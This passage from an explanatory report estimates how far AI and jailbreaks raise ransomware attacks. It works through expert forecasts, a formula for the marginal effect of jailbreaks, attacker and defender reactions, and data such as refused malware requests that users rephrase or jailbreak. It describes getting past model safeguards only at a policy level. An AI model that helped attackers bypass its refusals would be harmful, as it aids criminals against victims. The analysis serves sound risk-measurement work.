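| Gangs | 10 | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attempts per gang | 200 | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Total attempts, from the most likely values | 2,000 | About 2,600 | About 4,400 |

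Multiplying the most likely values gives about 29% more attempts with the AI of late 2025 and more than twice as many with the stronger AI. This is only a rough estimate, because the full model averages over the whole ranges, whose high upper ends would raise the result. The ranges are also wide enough to include fewer attacks than before.

The human experts expected much larger increases in total risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. They also disagreed with each other, most of all about quantities such as the number of attackers. This may be partly because such quantities have no upper limit, while a probability cannot exceed 100%.

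The experts also disagreed on substance. Some argued that the hardest part of becoming a ransomware affiliate is getting accepted, which AI does not make easier, and pointed out that LockBit had asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could work alone with leaked ransomware, especially in countries with weak law enforcement. Sceptics replied that victims pay gangs that have a known name and a site for publishing stolen files, and newcomers have neither.

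Those who thought AI would be useful to criminals argued that each gang could attempt more attacks, because the most time-consuming work was technical and AI could do much of it. Their opponents doubted that gangs would want to attack far more often, since that would draw attention to them.

One expert suggested a higher number of gangs because existing groups might switch from other targets to small businesses. The scenario would then show more attackers and more attacks, though the worldwide totals might not have risen. Adding up the nine scenarios would not solve this problem, because they do not cover every kind of attack.

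#### What the forecasts leave out

Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, having already bypassed its safeguards or altered an open-weight model. This is their most important assumption for the argument about jailbreaks, because it means the forecasts measure the total effect of AI and cannot show how much jailbreaks add.

The researchers suggest a way to fix this, which is to include the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. They left it out because jailbreaks still worked even on leading models. With that probability, the marginal effect would be roughly:

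attempts added by jailbreaks = attempts added by AI × (share of attackers with access when jailbreaks exist − share with access when they don't)

In the ransomware example, AI adds about 580 attempts. If all the attackers could get unrestricted AI with jailbreaks, and 80% still could without them, jailbreaks would account for 580 × 0.2 = 116 attempts, or about 6% of the original 2,000. If only 20% could get it without jailbreaks, jailbreaks would account for 464 attempts. Both shares are invented, because nobody has measured either. The formula also treats all attackers alike, although those who depend on jailbreaks may be less active than the rest.

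Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. The forecasts also became outdated quickly. To represent the best AI of the time, the team used a model that solved 55% of the Cybench tasks it attempted and an agent that solved 12.5% of BountyBench. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could break into the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network by itself. The column for stronger AI may now be closer to reality than the one for late 2025, though it too describes success on particular tests and gives little information about agents that carry out whole attacks.

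### How attackers and defenders respond

A more basic objection is that the four factors affect one another. Higher profits attract more attackers, and more damage leads to stronger defences. A model that estimates each factor separately and then multiplies them can leave out these reactions, which may matter more than the direct effect of AI.

In the earlier example, 128 of 2,000 ransomware attempts succeeded. If AI doubled the success rate to 12.8% and changed nothing else, 256 would succeed. If the extra profit then attracted enough criminals to raise attempts to 4,000, there would be 512 successes. But if businesses responded by improving their defences until only 4% of attempts succeeded, those 4,000 attempts would produce 160. The same AI could therefore quadruple successful attacks or raise them by a quarter, depending on reactions that the original estimate left out, even though attempts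 double in both cases.

Murray and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They note that a higher chance of success might attract more attackers, and they list as a limitation that they did not model defence in detail. They kept defences constant partly because they expected attackers to adopt AI sooner than defenders.

Asking experts directly how much damage they expect might be better, since they could take into account how people respond. But two experts might give the same answer for incompatible reasons, or different answers because they had imagined different attacks. Estimating the factors separately makes it easier to see where people disagree, such as over whether newcomers can manage without a known gang. That helps in deciding what to measure next, but for predicting the number of attacks, it probably does not make up for ignoring how people respond.

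### Data that would reveal the effect of jailbreaks

Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI recommend tracking signs besides total losses, including AI-generated code in malware, discussion of AI tools on criminal forums and changes in the jobs that fraud operations offer. These would show whether criminals are adopting AI. Isolating the effect of jailbreaks would require data on what happens when they become easier or harder to use while the available AI stays the same.

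AI companies already hold some of the relevant data. They could report how many accounts asked for malware and were refused, and how many of those gave up, rephrased the request or found a jailbreak. Some people who seem to give up will have moved to an uncensored model, so the companies would need to compare their records with evidence from victims, seized servers and underground services.

A provider's fix for a popular jailbreak would allow a more direct test. Suppose that in the month before the fix, investigators record 500 attacks by groups that relied on the jailbreak and 500 by similar groups that use only open-weight models. The next month, they record 350 and 450. Attacks by the open-weight groups fell by 10%, so attacks by the jailbreak users would probably have fallen by about 50 without the fix. They fell by 150, so the jailbreak had been adding an estimated 100 attacks a month.

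Investigators would have to keep counting for several months, because attackers may return once they have switched to another model. They would also need to know which groups used which models, and they rarely know this now. Taking a whole model offline, as Anthropic briefly did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, is a less useful test because it removes the model's ordinary help as well as any help attackers got through jailbreaks.

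Attack counts would have to improve too. Verizon or a similar organisation could publish a separate series using only contributors that supplied data every year, so that adding contributors would not look like a rise in attacks. Security companies could report attempts, including failed ones, per protected computer. They could also group attempts that appear to come from the same attacker, which would help distinguish a thousand newcomers from one experienced gang running a thousand agents.
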